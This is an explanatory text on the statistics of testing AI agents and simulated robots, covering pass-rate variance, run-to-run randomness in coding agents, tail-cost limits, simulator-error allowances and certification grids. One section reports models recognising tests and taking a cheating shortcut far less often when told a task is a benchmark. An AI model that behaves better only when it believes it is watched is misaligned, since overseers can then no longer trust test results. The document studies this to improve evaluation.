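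The variance of the average pass rate has two parts for this reason. Let S be the number of scenarios and r the number of times the agent runs each one. Every scenario has its own pass probability, pᵢ. The between-scenario variance, B, is the variance of these probabilities, and is large when some scenarios are much harder than others. The within-scenario variance, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and is large when the agent's results change from run to run. The variance of the average is then

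B/S + W/(S · r).

The average of r runs of one scenario varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/r, and pᵢ itself varies from scenario to scenario with variance B. The total variance for a typical scenario is therefore B + W/r, and averaging over S independent scenarios divides this by S. Extra runs shrink only the W term, so B/S remains however often the agent repeats the suite.

For example, suppose an agent runs 20 scenarios ten times each. It passes 18 of them every time and fails the other two every time, so it passes 180 of its 200 runs, or 90%. Results don't vary within scenarios, so W is 0. B is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the standard error is √(0.09/20), or 6.7 percentage points. Treating the runs as 200 independent trials would give √(0.09/200), or 2.1 points, less than a third of the correct figure.

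The smaller figure would be correct if the agent had a 90% chance of passing each scenario, because B would then be 0 and W would be 0.09. Both cases can produce a total of 180 passes, so a report needs to include the results for each scenario.

The error also changes the verdict. With the exact binomial method, 180 passes in 200 trials give a 95% lower limit of 85.8%, which is in the band for human review. The ten repeats added no information in this example, so the correct count is 18 passes in 20 trials. That gives a lower limit of 71.7%, which is in the band for rejection.

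Most agents fall between these extremes. For pass-or-fail results, B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p now stands for the overall pass probability, and the share that comes from B is called the intraclass correlation, ρ. The runs are worth about

S · r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent trials. If half of the variance lies between scenarios, ρ is 0.5 and the 200 runs are worth about 36 trials. Running 200 different scenarios once each would be worth the full 200. New scenarios therefore improve the estimate more than repeats do, unless they cost much more to write.

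An agent's results on different scenarios can also depend on one another. An agent that doesn't know a regulation will probably fail every scenario built on it, including the cases on either side of a threshold. A suite with two scenarios for each of 15 regulations may then be equivalent to closer to 15 independent trials than 30. As with REBAR's observables, a cautious tester would count a regulation as passed only if the agent passed all of its scenarios.

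### How much agents vary from run to run

Researchers have only recently begun to put error bars on tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate them, compare two models on the same questions, and plan the size of a test. Bowyer and colleagues published their work on small tests in 2025. Agents add a difficulty because they work in many steps, and a small change in an early step can alter everything after it.

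Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. Three open-weight models attempted every problem ten times with each combination of two tool sets and two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to luck.

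Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero didn't solve the problem. The model should then always pick its most likely next token (a word or word fragment), but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks highest. The model Qwen3-32B made two attempts at the same task at temperature zero, and they were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task. Tuan and Sanyal run their judge at temperature zero to make its verdicts deterministic, so it would be worth checking that it gives the same verdict twice on the same input.

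One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the problems with one set of tools, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Every run used the same 500 problems, so that spread reflects only the within-scenario variance, W, which is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The total variance, p(1 − p), is about 0.23, which leaves about 0.11 for B, so roughly half of the variance comes from differences between the problems.

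The standard error for new problems of the same kind is then about 2.1 points after one run and 1.6 points after ten. Someone who counted the ten runs as 5,000 independent trials would get 0.7 points. Running ten times as much computation mainly gives a more precise score for those 500 problems. This helps in comparing two agents on the benchmark, but less in predicting how either will do on a company's own code.

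Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for such comparisons. The usual formula is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ², where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the improvement to detect. That many runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of size Δ at the 5% significance level. When σ is 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later study of coding agents, follows their advice to run each task several times and to plan the number of runs in advance.

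Repeated runs are more valuable when consistency matters. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but solved only 15.5% in all five. A company whose agent handles the same request every day should care more about the lower figure.

An approval rule based on a pass rate has to specify how to count repeated runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times on 32 combinations of task and simulated user. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16, so it passed 97% at least once and 47% every time. Under the 95% rule, a company that let the agent retry until it passed would approve it, while one that required five passes out of five would reject it. An average score can hide this inconsistency. The model's overall quality score hardly changed between runs, with a standard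 deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found an even larger swing on one expense-reimbursement task. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. A single run could have made the two look equally bad. Three runs suggest that Doubao has a consistent fault that a developer could track down, whereas Qwen can nearly do the task, but not reliably.

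### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than with real customers, so its passes are weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment, however many there are. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

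Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task. But if a company's simulation is as easy to recognise as that prompt, more trials will only give a tighter limit around the 7% rate, which applies when the model knows it is being tested.

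## Limits on average cost, tail cost and failure for simulated robots

Many robot tests record a cost for each trial, such as the energy used or the distance from the goal, because a pass rate doesn't distinguish a robot that misses its target by a centimetre from one that misses by a metre. Vincent and colleagues show how to turn a list of simulated costs into upper limits on the average cost, a quantile of the cost, and the average cost of the worst runs. The limits hold for any distribution of costs.

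The method applies to a fixed policy, the rule or list of actions that controls the robot. The tester runs the policy n times, sorts the costs from lowest to highest, and calculates each limit from the sorted list. When runs are scored only as pass or fail, the method uses the exact binomial limit.

### Three ways to summarise cost

The expected cost is the average cost over an unlimited number of trials. The value-at-risk at level τ, a term from finance, is the τ-quantile of the cost, the lowest value that at least a fraction τ of trials do not exceed. The conditional value-at-risk is the mean cost of the worst fraction 1 − τ of trials.

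Suppose a delivery robot does $10 of damage on 90% of its trips, $50 on 9% and $1,000 on the remaining 1%. Its expected cost is $23.50. Its 95% value-at-risk is $50, because only 90% of trips cost less than that and 99% cost that much or less. Its conditional value-at-risk, the average cost of the worst 5% of trips, is $240, because those trips consist of the 1% that cost $1,000 and another 4% that cost $50.

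If the rare accident costs $10,000 instead, the expected cost rises to $113.50 and the conditional value-at-risk to $2,040, but the value-at-risk stays at $50. Value-at-risk is a quantile, so it doesn't depend on how bad the runs beyond it are. This makes it a poor measure of catastrophic risk, but also much easier to bound.

### Reading a quantile limit off the sorted costs

Suppose a tester has 100 trials and wants a 95% upper limit on v, the 90% quantile of cost. Each trial has at most a 90% chance of a cost below v, so the number of such trials behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads at most 90% of the time. The chance that 96 or more trials have costs below v is at most 2.4%. Otherwise, the 96th lowest cost is at least v, so the tester can use it as the limit. The 95th lowest cost would be too low up to 5.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed.

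In general, the limit is the kth lowest cost, where k is the smallest number for which F(k − 1; n, τ) is at least 1 − δ. F is the binomial sum from the exact limit, applied here to the number of trials that cost less than the quantile.

With too few trials, even the highest observed cost isn't a valid upper limit on a quantile. The probability that all n trials fall below the τ quantile can be as high as τⁿ, so τⁿ must be no more than δ. At 95% confidence, a limit on the 90% quantile needs at least 29 trials, the 95% quantile 59, and the 99% quantile 299. If no trial fails, 59 and 299 trials also give upper limits of 5% and 1% on the failure probability. The two calculations are equivalent if the tester counts any cost above a chosen threshold as a failure.

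Statisticians have known this rule since 1945, but Vincent and colleagues found that several recent papers used looser ones.

### Why the mean and the tail need a known maximum

A limit on the mean has to account for the whole distribution of costs, including runs more expensive than any the tester has seen. The calculation has four steps:

1. For every cost x, find the share of trials that cost x or less. Plotted against x, this share forms a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/n.
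2. Lower the whole staircase by ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). A theorem called the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality guarantees that the true curve lies on or above the lowered one everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The lowered staircase stops at 1 − ε, so it leaves a share ε of runs unaccounted for. Assume that all of them have the maximum possible cost, M.
4. Calculate the mean of this pessimistic distribution.

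In effect, the tester throws away the cheapest trials, up to a share ε of the total, and replaces them with trials of cost M. If J₍ᵢ₎ is the ith lowest cost and k is the smallest number for which k/n is at least ε, the limit is

ε · M + (k/n − ε) · J₍ₖ₎ + (1/n) · Σ J₍ᵢ₎, summed over i = k + 1, …, n.

With 100 trials at 95% confidence, ε is 12.2%. The tester replaces the 12 cheapest trials and about a quarter of the 13th.

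The limit on conditional value-at-risk uses the same lowered staircase, but averages only the top 1 − τ of it. The pessimistic share ε then takes up a larger fraction of the average. This table shows the limits for a robot that costs exactly $20 in every trial:

| Trials | Mean, if the maximum is $100 | Mean, if the maximum is $1,000 | Mean of the worst 10%, if the maximum is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
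| 100 | $29.80 | $139.90 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $23.10 | $57.90 | $51.00 |
| 10,000 | $21.00 | $32.00 | $29.80 |

After 100 trials, the limit on the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes is still the maximum possible cost, because ε is larger than 10%. It takes 150 trials for the limit to fall below that maximum. For the worst 1% it takes 14,979 trials, while a limit on the 99% quantile needs only 299.

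Any method for putting an upper limit on the average cost needs some assumption about extreme costs. Suppose one run in a million costs a billion dollars. That possibility adds $1,000 to the mean, but 1,000 trials have a 99.9% chance of missing it. If costs have no maximum, a rarer and costlier accident could always push the mean above any proposed limit. The 99% quantile barely changes, because such an accident affects only one run in a million.

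In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) simulated a coupon-collecting process that has no known maximum length. After 100 runs the average was 13.1, and their interval for the mean ran from 10.1 to infinity. Their interval for the 30% quantile ran from 9 to 11. They also use one DKW band to bound quantiles, tail averages and other measures of risk together, without dividing the error rate δ among them, but each limit is somewhat looser than one computed for a single measure. For the 70% quantile with 100 trials and δ = 0.2, the band's upper limit is the 79th lowest cost, while the rule for a single quantile gives the 75th.

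A maximum far above typical values also widens the confidence interval for the average. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues tested an agent on the video game Breakout, where the highest possible score is 864. After 10,000 games, the average was 25.8 and the 95% interval ran from 24.8 to 37.5. Almost all of the gap between the average and the upper limit comes from assigning the maximum score to 1.4% of games.

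To bound a robot's total cost, a tester can often find the highest cost of a single time step and multiply it by the number of steps. When that isn't possible, Vincent and colleagues suggest capping the cost at a chosen value. The limit then applies to the capped cost, so if the cap is $1,000, a $50,000 accident counts as $1,000.

### What low variance buys

A robot whose costs hardly vary should need fewer trials than an erratic one, but the above limit on the mean doesn't use the variance. For costs between 0 and 1, the limit can be as much as ε above the observed average. This is the same margin as in Hoeffding's inequality, the best-known limit of this kind.

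Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a limit that does use the variance. It adds the following margin to the average, where s² is the variance estimated from the trials:

√(2s² · ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The next table compares the margins for costs between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, at one-sided 95% confidence.

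| Method | Margin after 100 trials | Margin after 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.122 | 0.039 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.114 | 0.017 |
| Normal approximation | 0.016 | 0.005 |

Hoeffding's margin is the same for any standard deviation because it has to be wide enough for the worst case, in which half the runs cost 0, half cost 1, and the standard deviation is 0.5.

After 100 trials, the part of the empirical Bernstein margin that depends on the variance is only 0.027. The other 0.087 corrects for the risk that the trials understate the variance, for example because they include no high-cost runs. This correction shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the variance part in proportion to 1/√n. Low variance therefore helps very little at 100 trials, but by 1,000 trials the two parts are equal and the total is less than half of Hoeffding's margin.

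At 100 trials, the normal approximation gives a margin one-seventh as wide as empirical Bernstein's because it leaves out the correction and treats the estimated variance as exact. This can make the limit badly wrong. A robot that costs 0 in 99% of runs and 1 in the rest has a mean cost of 0.01 and, again, a standard deviation of almost exactly 0.1. About 37% of the time, all 100 trials will cost 0. The normal approximation then gives an upper limit of 0, so a limit that should fail 5% of the time fails 37% of the time. If the costs cluster in a bell shape around their mean, the normal margin is about right, but the tester would have to know that from something other than the trials.

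Newer methods give narrower limits and keep the guarantee. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) presents one that works for any costs with known bounds. To check whether the mean could be 0.3, the tester imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that costs will be lower. The gambler picks a stake λ before each trial, and a trial with cost x multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(0.3 − x). If the true mean is 0.3, the gambler can't expect to make money and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 therefore rules out a mean of 0.3 at 95% confidence.

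If every trial has a cost of 0.2 and λ is 1, the gambler's money grows by 10% per trial and passes $20 after 32 trials. At that point, Hoeffding's upper limit is still 0.42 and the empirical Bernstein limit is 0.48. A single trial with a cost of 1 would reduce the gambler's money by 70%, so the method also responds to rare high-cost trials.

In *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) proved that with many trials the betting intervals are narrower than existing empirical Bernstein intervals. In *STaR-Bets*, Voráček and Orabona (2025) improved the results for a fixed number of trials by adjusting each stake to the money still needed and the trials left. A tester with numerical scores and a few hundred trials would probably do better with one of these methods than with Vincent and colleagues' limit on the mean, though finding a betting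 limit requires a computer search instead of a short formula.

### Tests on simulated robots

Vincent and colleagues tested their confidence limits on three simple robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator: a running "half cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a swimmer. Each robot followed a fixed sequence of 20 actions that an optimiser had chosen, and only its starting state was random. The researchers calculated each limit from 100 trials with δ = 0.2, repeated this 1,000 times with fresh trials, and compared the results with an estimate of the true value from 10,000 runs.

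All four kinds of limit were correct at least 80% of the time, as the proofs guarantee. The limits on the 70% quantile and the failure probability were "quite tight", while those on the mean and the worst 30% of runs were "somewhat loose". The difference comes from the formulas. With these settings, ε is 9%, almost a third of the worst 30%, so nearly a third of the tail average comes from the assumed maximum rather than the trials.

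These conditions were undemanding, because an error rate of one in five is too high for most safety decisions and a 70% quantile gives little information about rare accidents. At 95% confidence, the assumed maximum would make up 41% of the tail average.

The researchers also tested an acceptance rule. They required the ant to keep its body within a set range of heights in at least 70% of runs, and accepted a policy if the upper limit on its failure probability was 30% or less. With ten trials and δ = 0.2, they accepted a policy if it failed at most once. They applied the rule 1,000 times to each of 20 randomly generated policies. The acceptance rates closely matched those predicted by theory, and policies that didn't meet the requirement passed less than 20% of the time.

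With few trials, the rule also rejects many good policies. By the binomial formula, a policy that succeeds in 80% of runs, well above the requirement, has only a 38% chance of acceptance after ten trials. With 100 trials the rule allows up to 25 failures, and the same policy has a 91% chance. The error rate δ limits the chance of accepting a bad policy at any number of trials, but a developer needs more trials to make it likely that a good policy will pass.

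A tester who wants a cost limit for a policy that has passed a safety test should run new trials to calculate it. The policy may have passed because of lucky trials, and the costs in those trials may also be unusually low.

### An allowance for simulator error

All these limits apply to the simulated robot. To extend them to the real one, Vincent and colleagues add an allowance, α, for simulator error. They assume that for every cost x, the share of runs with a cost of x or less is at most α higher in the simulator than in reality. When runs are scored only as pass or fail, this means the real failure probability is at most α higher than the simulated one.

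The limit on the real failure probability is then the ordinary limit plus α. More trials shrink the ordinary limit towards the observed failure rate but don't change α, so the total can never fall below α. The table shows how many failure-free trials it takes to reach a total limit of 1% at 95% confidence.

| Allowance α | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.9% | 2,995 |
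| 1% or more | No number is enough |

To limit the real quantile at level τ, the tester limits the simulated quantile at level τ + α. If α is 5%, a limit on the real 90% quantile requires a limit on the simulated 95% quantile, and the minimum number of trials rises from 29 to 59. For the mean and tail costs, the tester adds α to ε, which shifts more weight to the maximum cost.

Leaving out the allowance for simulator error lowers the guaranteed confidence more when there are more trials. Suppose the simulator is off by two percentage points and the tester ignores this when calculating a 95% limit on the mean. The guaranteed confidence falls to 88% with 100 trials and to 50% with 1,000, because the limit gets tighter with more trials and leaves less room for the simulator's error.

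The researchers tested the allowance by varying the randomness in the ant's starting state, so that the "real" ant differed from the simulated one. They tried allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. Whenever the true difference was within the allowance, the limit held at least as often as its stated confidence level required.

In that experiment they could measure the difference because the "real" robot was also a simulation. With a physical robot, α is an assumption. They acknowledge that choosing it "may be challenging", and the simulated trials cannot show whether it is large enough. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) likewise object that the result is valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and that a cautious assumption widens the limit. The alternative is to measure the gap with real trials, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation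 with Imperfect Simulators* does.

The allowance also covers only how many runs get worse, not how much worse they get, which is another reason the mean and the tail need a maximum cost. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) instead measures the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects both how much probability moves and how far. This removes the need for a maximum cost, but the paper's practical procedure is for linear systems, and a robot hand that makes and breaks contact with an object is not linear.

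### Choosing the best of several policies

Developers usually test more than one policy. Suppose a team tests 100 policies, calculates a 95% limit for each, and deploys the one with the lowest limit. If the policies are identical, the lowest limit belongs to the one with the luckiest trials. That limit is correct only if all 100 limits are correct, and the probability of this can be as low as 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

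To keep the overall error rate at δ when choosing among m policies, Vincent and colleagues calculate each limit with the smaller error rate

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m).

The probability that all m limits are correct is then at least 1 − δ, so the chosen policy's limit is correct with at least that probability. The number of failure-free trials each policy needs for a 1% limit grows slowly with m. It is 299 for a single policy, 594 when choosing among 20, and 754 when choosing among 100. The formula requires separate random trials for each policy. If the team runs every policy on the same random scenes, it should use δ/m instead, which is only slightly stricter.

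The researchers used the Shadow Hand, a simulated robot hand, to demonstrate the problem. They generated 20 plans for turning over an egg of standard weight and friction. They then ran each plan 30 times, randomly varying the egg's density and friction. From these runs, they calculated a limit on the 70% quantile of each plan's cost, with δ = 0.2, and picked the plan with the lowest limit.

Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected limit was too low more than 20% of the time, while the corrected limit met its target. With 30 runs per plan, the correction means using the fourth-highest cost as the limit rather than the seventh-highest. Some earlier papers on choosing robot policies by their limits omitted this correction.

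A team can also avoid the correction by choosing a policy with one set of trials and calculating its limit from a new set. The policy is then fixed before the new trials, as the basic method requires. This is often the better option when there are many candidates, because only the chosen policy needs a long test.

Sometimes the team only needs to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting approach to this comparison. A gambler wins money whenever the new policy scores higher, and the team can stop testing once the gambler has won enough, without raising the error rate. On existing data from real and simulated robots, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that set the number of trials in advance. It also separated policies faster when the scores gave partial credit for unfinished tasks.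 The winning policy can still be unsafe, so it needs its own failure limit before deployment.

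## Finding the conditions in which an agent passes

A buyer needs to know in which conditions an agent works, as well as how often. One approach is to divide the operating conditions into a grid, for example by the amount of sensor and motor noise, and calculate a separate confidence limit for each cell. The cells that pass form the agent's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its owner may use it.

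*CORE-RL*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Ericsson, applies this approach to control policies that vendors supply as sealed software. The buyer can send sensor readings to the policy and see which actions it returns, but can't inspect its code or training.

### Why ending early counts as a failure

A trial in *CORE-RL* fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, d, which is the highest total cost allowed in one trial. The simulator adds to this cost whenever the robot breaks a safety rule.

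Safety violations add up over time, so a robot that falls over immediately has little chance to break any rules. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run without exceeding a speed limit. With perfect sensors, one of its policies went over the safety budget in 97.5% of trials. With 5% sensor noise, that figure dropped to zero, but the ant failed to complete its task in 85.7% of trials. A tester who counted only safety violations would have mistaken this failure for safety and approved the policy.

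A policy with two moderate faults can also fail the joint criterion. For one simulated car, the upper limit was 2.0% for missing the goal and 3.4% for exceeding the budget. Both were below the researchers' 5% threshold, but the upper limit for failing in either way was 5.1%.

The result still depends on how the buyer defines the goal and the budget, and both need equal care. The researchers set the budget, d, at 100. For the best ant policy, the average limit across one set of noise tests was 3.2% with that budget, but 37.6% with a budget of 50 and 79.5% with 25. Sensor noise reduced the same policy's average reward from 2,863 to −52, yet 8% of its trials still passed, so some of those ants may have met the goal by staying upright without getting anywhere.

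### Ten of twelve policies rejected

The researchers tested three simulated robots: the ant, a car, and a simpler "point" robot. The car and the point robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Each robot had four policies, one from each of four learning algorithms: the standard PPO and TRPO, and a "Lagrangian" version of each that penalises safety violations during training. Every policy ran 10,000 trials in every cell.

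A cell passes if the 90% upper confidence limit on its joint failure probability is no higher than the acceptance threshold p*, which is 5%. An agent with no failures needs 45 trials to pass a cell, because 0.95⁴⁵ is 9.9%, just under the 10% error rate. An agent with one failure needs 77 trials, and one with 100 failures needs 2,275.

Without added noise, the Lagrangian version of TRPO had the lowest failure rate on all three robots, and only two of the 12 policies passed.

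| Robot | Failure rate of the best policy | Upper limit | Verdict | Failure rates of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass | 81% to 99.9% |
| Point | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass | 8% to 12% |
| Car | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail | 14% to 20% |

The researchers then added noise to the sensor readings, to the actuators that carry out the policy's actions, or to both. They used bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and uniform noise, at 0, 5% or 10% of each signal's range. The other nine policies failed in every cell. The best policy for each robot passed in these:

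| Robot | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | No noise only | Actuator noise up to 5% |
| Point | Actuator noise up to 10% | Actuator noise up to 10% |
| Car | Actuator noise of 5% and 10%, but not zero | None |

None of the policies could handle 5% sensor noise, where their failure rates ranged from 25% to 92%. The grid has no cells between 0 and 5%, so a buyer whose sensors have 1% noise can't tell from these results whether a policy will work.

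A third kind of noise, meant to imitate an attacker, had strengths of 0, 0.03 and 0.06. The point robot passed all nine of these cells, the ant seven and the car two. The ant failed only 3% of trials under an attack of 0.06 on its sensors but 91% under uniform noise of 0.05, probably because the two strengths are on different scales. The paper scales the random noise to each signal's range but doesn't say that it scales the attacks. A buyer can use a certified noise range only if they can convert it into the units of the real sensors.

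### A car that passed only with faulty actuators

The car passed with 5% and 10% Gaussian actuator noise, where its limits were 4.9% and 4.8%, but did not pass with no noise, where its limit was 5.1%. This pattern makes little sense, and the most likely explanation is luck.

To pass one of these cells, a policy may fail at most 450 of its 10,000 trials. The researchers ran the car without disturbance in three batches, and it failed 460, 481 and 459 times. If its true failure probability is 4.6%, it has about a one-in-three chance of passing any given cell, even if actuator noise makes no difference. A map of such results will have passes and failures scattered by chance.

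The car's "fail" therefore means only that the trials didn't show it was safe enough. They didn't show it was too dangerous either, since that would require a lower limit above 5%. It would be clearer to report each agent as certified, shown to be unacceptable, or undecided. This car is undecided, and if its true failure probability is 4.6%, it would need about 28,000 trials per cell to have an 80% chance of passing.

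The paper's summary is also less reliable than its tables. In the table, the car passed seven of 12 cells, including every cell with a delay of two or five time steps, and failed all three with no delay. Yet the text describes the car as unreliable when its actions are delayed.

### The cost of testing many cells

Suppose a tester divides the operating conditions into 100 cells, and the agent's true failure probability is just above 5% in all of them. None should get a certificate. But with 45 trials per cell, each cell has almost a 10% chance of showing no failures, so about ten will get a certificate.

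The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate δ by the number of cells, M. The chance of even one false certificate on the whole map is then at most δ. The number of failure-free trials each cell needs is

n = ln(M/δ) / −ln(1 − p*), rounded up.

| Cells | Error rate per cell | Failure-free trials per cell | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45 | 45 |
| 9 | 1.1% | 88 | 792 |
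| 15 | 0.67% | 98 | 1,470 |
| 75 | 0.13% | 130 | 9,750 |
| 100 | 0.10% | 135 | 13,500 |

The correction adds only about 45 trials per cell for each tenfold increase in the number of cells. Most of the trials come from having to test every cell separately. The slightly sharper formula that Vincent and colleagues use to choose among policies would save one trial per cell in the last row.

*CORE-RL* applies the Bonferroni correction separately to each policy's grid of 9, 12 or 15 cells. The paper's figure of 45 trials is for a single cell, so a buyer who used it for a whole grid would run too few trials. The researchers also tested each car policy on seven grids totalling 75 cells, which included changes to the car's weight, its tyre friction and the course layout. Each grid has an error rate of up to 10%, so the guaranteed confidence for all seven together is only 30%. Correcting for all 75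 cells would raise the minimum from 98 trials to at most 130, far fewer than the 10,000 they ran.

Without the correction, the limit for the undisturbed car would have been 4.9% and the car would have passed. Both verdicts are legitimate, but which one applies depends on when the buyer chooses the conditions of use. A buyer who looks at the finished map and uses whichever cells passed needs the correction, while one who decides before the test to use the car only in undisturbed conditions does not.

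Testing cells in a fixed order can avoid much of the extra testing. The tester chooses the order in advance, usually from easy to hard, tests each cell at the full error rate δ, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. The tester can issue a false certificate only if the first bad cell in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) uses this method for systems that decide which data to collect before they answer. With 20 policies, eight patterns of collected data, and δ and the allowed error both at 10%, each pattern needs 42 error-free cases. A general correction would require 71, and a single test with no correction would require 22.

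If the researchers had decided in advance to test the car in order of increasing actuator noise, its limits would have been 4.9% with no noise, 4.7% with 5% Gaussian noise and 4.6% with 10%. All three cells would have passed, and the odd gap in the map would have disappeared.

With this method, one early failure rules out every later cell, however good the agent is there. The tester also has to guess which conditions are easy, and can guess wrong. In tests on rearranged versions of the car's course, all four policies failed more often on the "mild" layouts than on the "hard" ones. The best policy failed 18.9% of the mild trials and 15.8% of the hard ones.

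### How pooling hides the fog

A tester could pool all the trials instead of separating them into cells, but the limit would then apply only to that mixture of conditions. Suppose a delivery robot completes 1,000 trials in clear weather and 20 in fog without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its failure probability is 0.3% for the pooled trials and 13.9% for fog alone. The pooled limit is valid for a mixture with about 2% fog. A robot that fails one foggy trip in ten would still have a 12% chance of passing all 20 fog trials.

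If the robot will work in a place where a fifth of trips are foggy, the tester can reweight the results to match. The upper limits on the failure rate are 16.8% in fog and 0.37% in clear weather, each at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together at 95%. The limit for the new mixture is 0.2 × 16.8% + 0.8 × 0.37%, or 3.7%, about 12 times the pooled figure. More clear-weather trials would barely lower this limit. To bring the limit for fog alone down to 1% at 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 failure-free trials in fog.

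REBAR's difficulty levels can mix clear and foggy flights in the same way. An appendix of *CORE-RL* also combines different conditions by reporting the mean limit across each grid. For the ant under attack, the mean is 3.2%, which the appendix marks as a pass at the 5% threshold. But two of the nine cells failed, with limits of 5.1% and 6.9%. An owner who relied on the mean would use the ant in conditions where it hadn't qualified.

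### Finding the point where behaviour changes

A grid shows whether an agent passes at the chosen settings. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) instead looked for the point at which the agent's behaviour changes. They varied one measured quantity at a time, such as the width of a gap between two parked cars, and labelled each setting by whether the agent should go or stop.

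For each setting, the study estimated the probability that the agent tries to get through ("commitment") and the probability that it succeeds without touching anything ("competence"). The failure boundary on each curve is the point where the probability crosses one half. If commitment is higher than competence, the agent is attempting gaps that it can't reliably get through.

The researchers tested seven driving agents on seven families of scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One agent was a scripted "expert" that gets information directly from the simulator. In the family with the parked cars, the gap shrank from 3.64 metres to nothing in 12 steps. The agent's car was 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers counted any gap narrower than 2.30 metres as blocked, to leave room for the mirrors and a safety margin.

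| Agent | Attempts the gap from | Passes cleanly from | Stops at blocked gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 of 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 of 12 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | Every width | 2.90 m | 0 of 12 |
| SimLingo | Every width | 3.38 m | 0 of 12 |

BridgeDrive and SimLingo drove on even when the parked cars touched each other, and BridgeDrive pushed one of them as far as 55 metres. Driving on can raise CARLA's standard driving score, because the score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other offences. On the blocked gaps, SimLingo averaged 52.2, while the three agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. But BridgeDrive behaved much like SimLingo and averaged only 36.1, so neither driving on nor stopping consistently scores higher.

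Bulat and colleagues therefore propose "decision accuracy", the average of the clean-pass rate where the agent should go and the stopping rate where it should stop. An agent that never moves scores 0.50. The expert scored 0.74, TFv6 scored 0.60, and BridgeDrive scored 0.26. Turning across oncoming traffic caused the most trouble. In 29 runs, the gaps between cars were too short and the agent needed to wait. The expert waited in 13 of them, TFv6 in six, BridgeDrive in three, and the other learned agents in none.

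A boundary found with one kind of obstacle may not apply to another. SimLingo needed a wider gap between the parked cars than any other agent, but when a vending machine and street barriers formed the gap, it got through a narrower one than any other agent, at 2.44 metres. Performance also does not always get worse as the task gets harder. When a vending machine and two bins stood at the roadside, TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing was in its lane, and it passed every time only at the setting where the objects stuck out furthest. Testing only the two ends of the range would have missed this.

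The researchers also tested a warehouse robot in another simulator, Isaac Sim, before and after further training. On obstacles that the training hadn't included, the original robot passed cleanly in 11 of 35 runs at passable gaps and stopped in all 15 runs at blocked ones. After further training of the whole model, it passed cleanly in all 35 runs at passable gaps but drove into the obstacle in all 15 runs at blocked ones. A developer who measured only successful passages would have seen a large improvement and missed the collisions.

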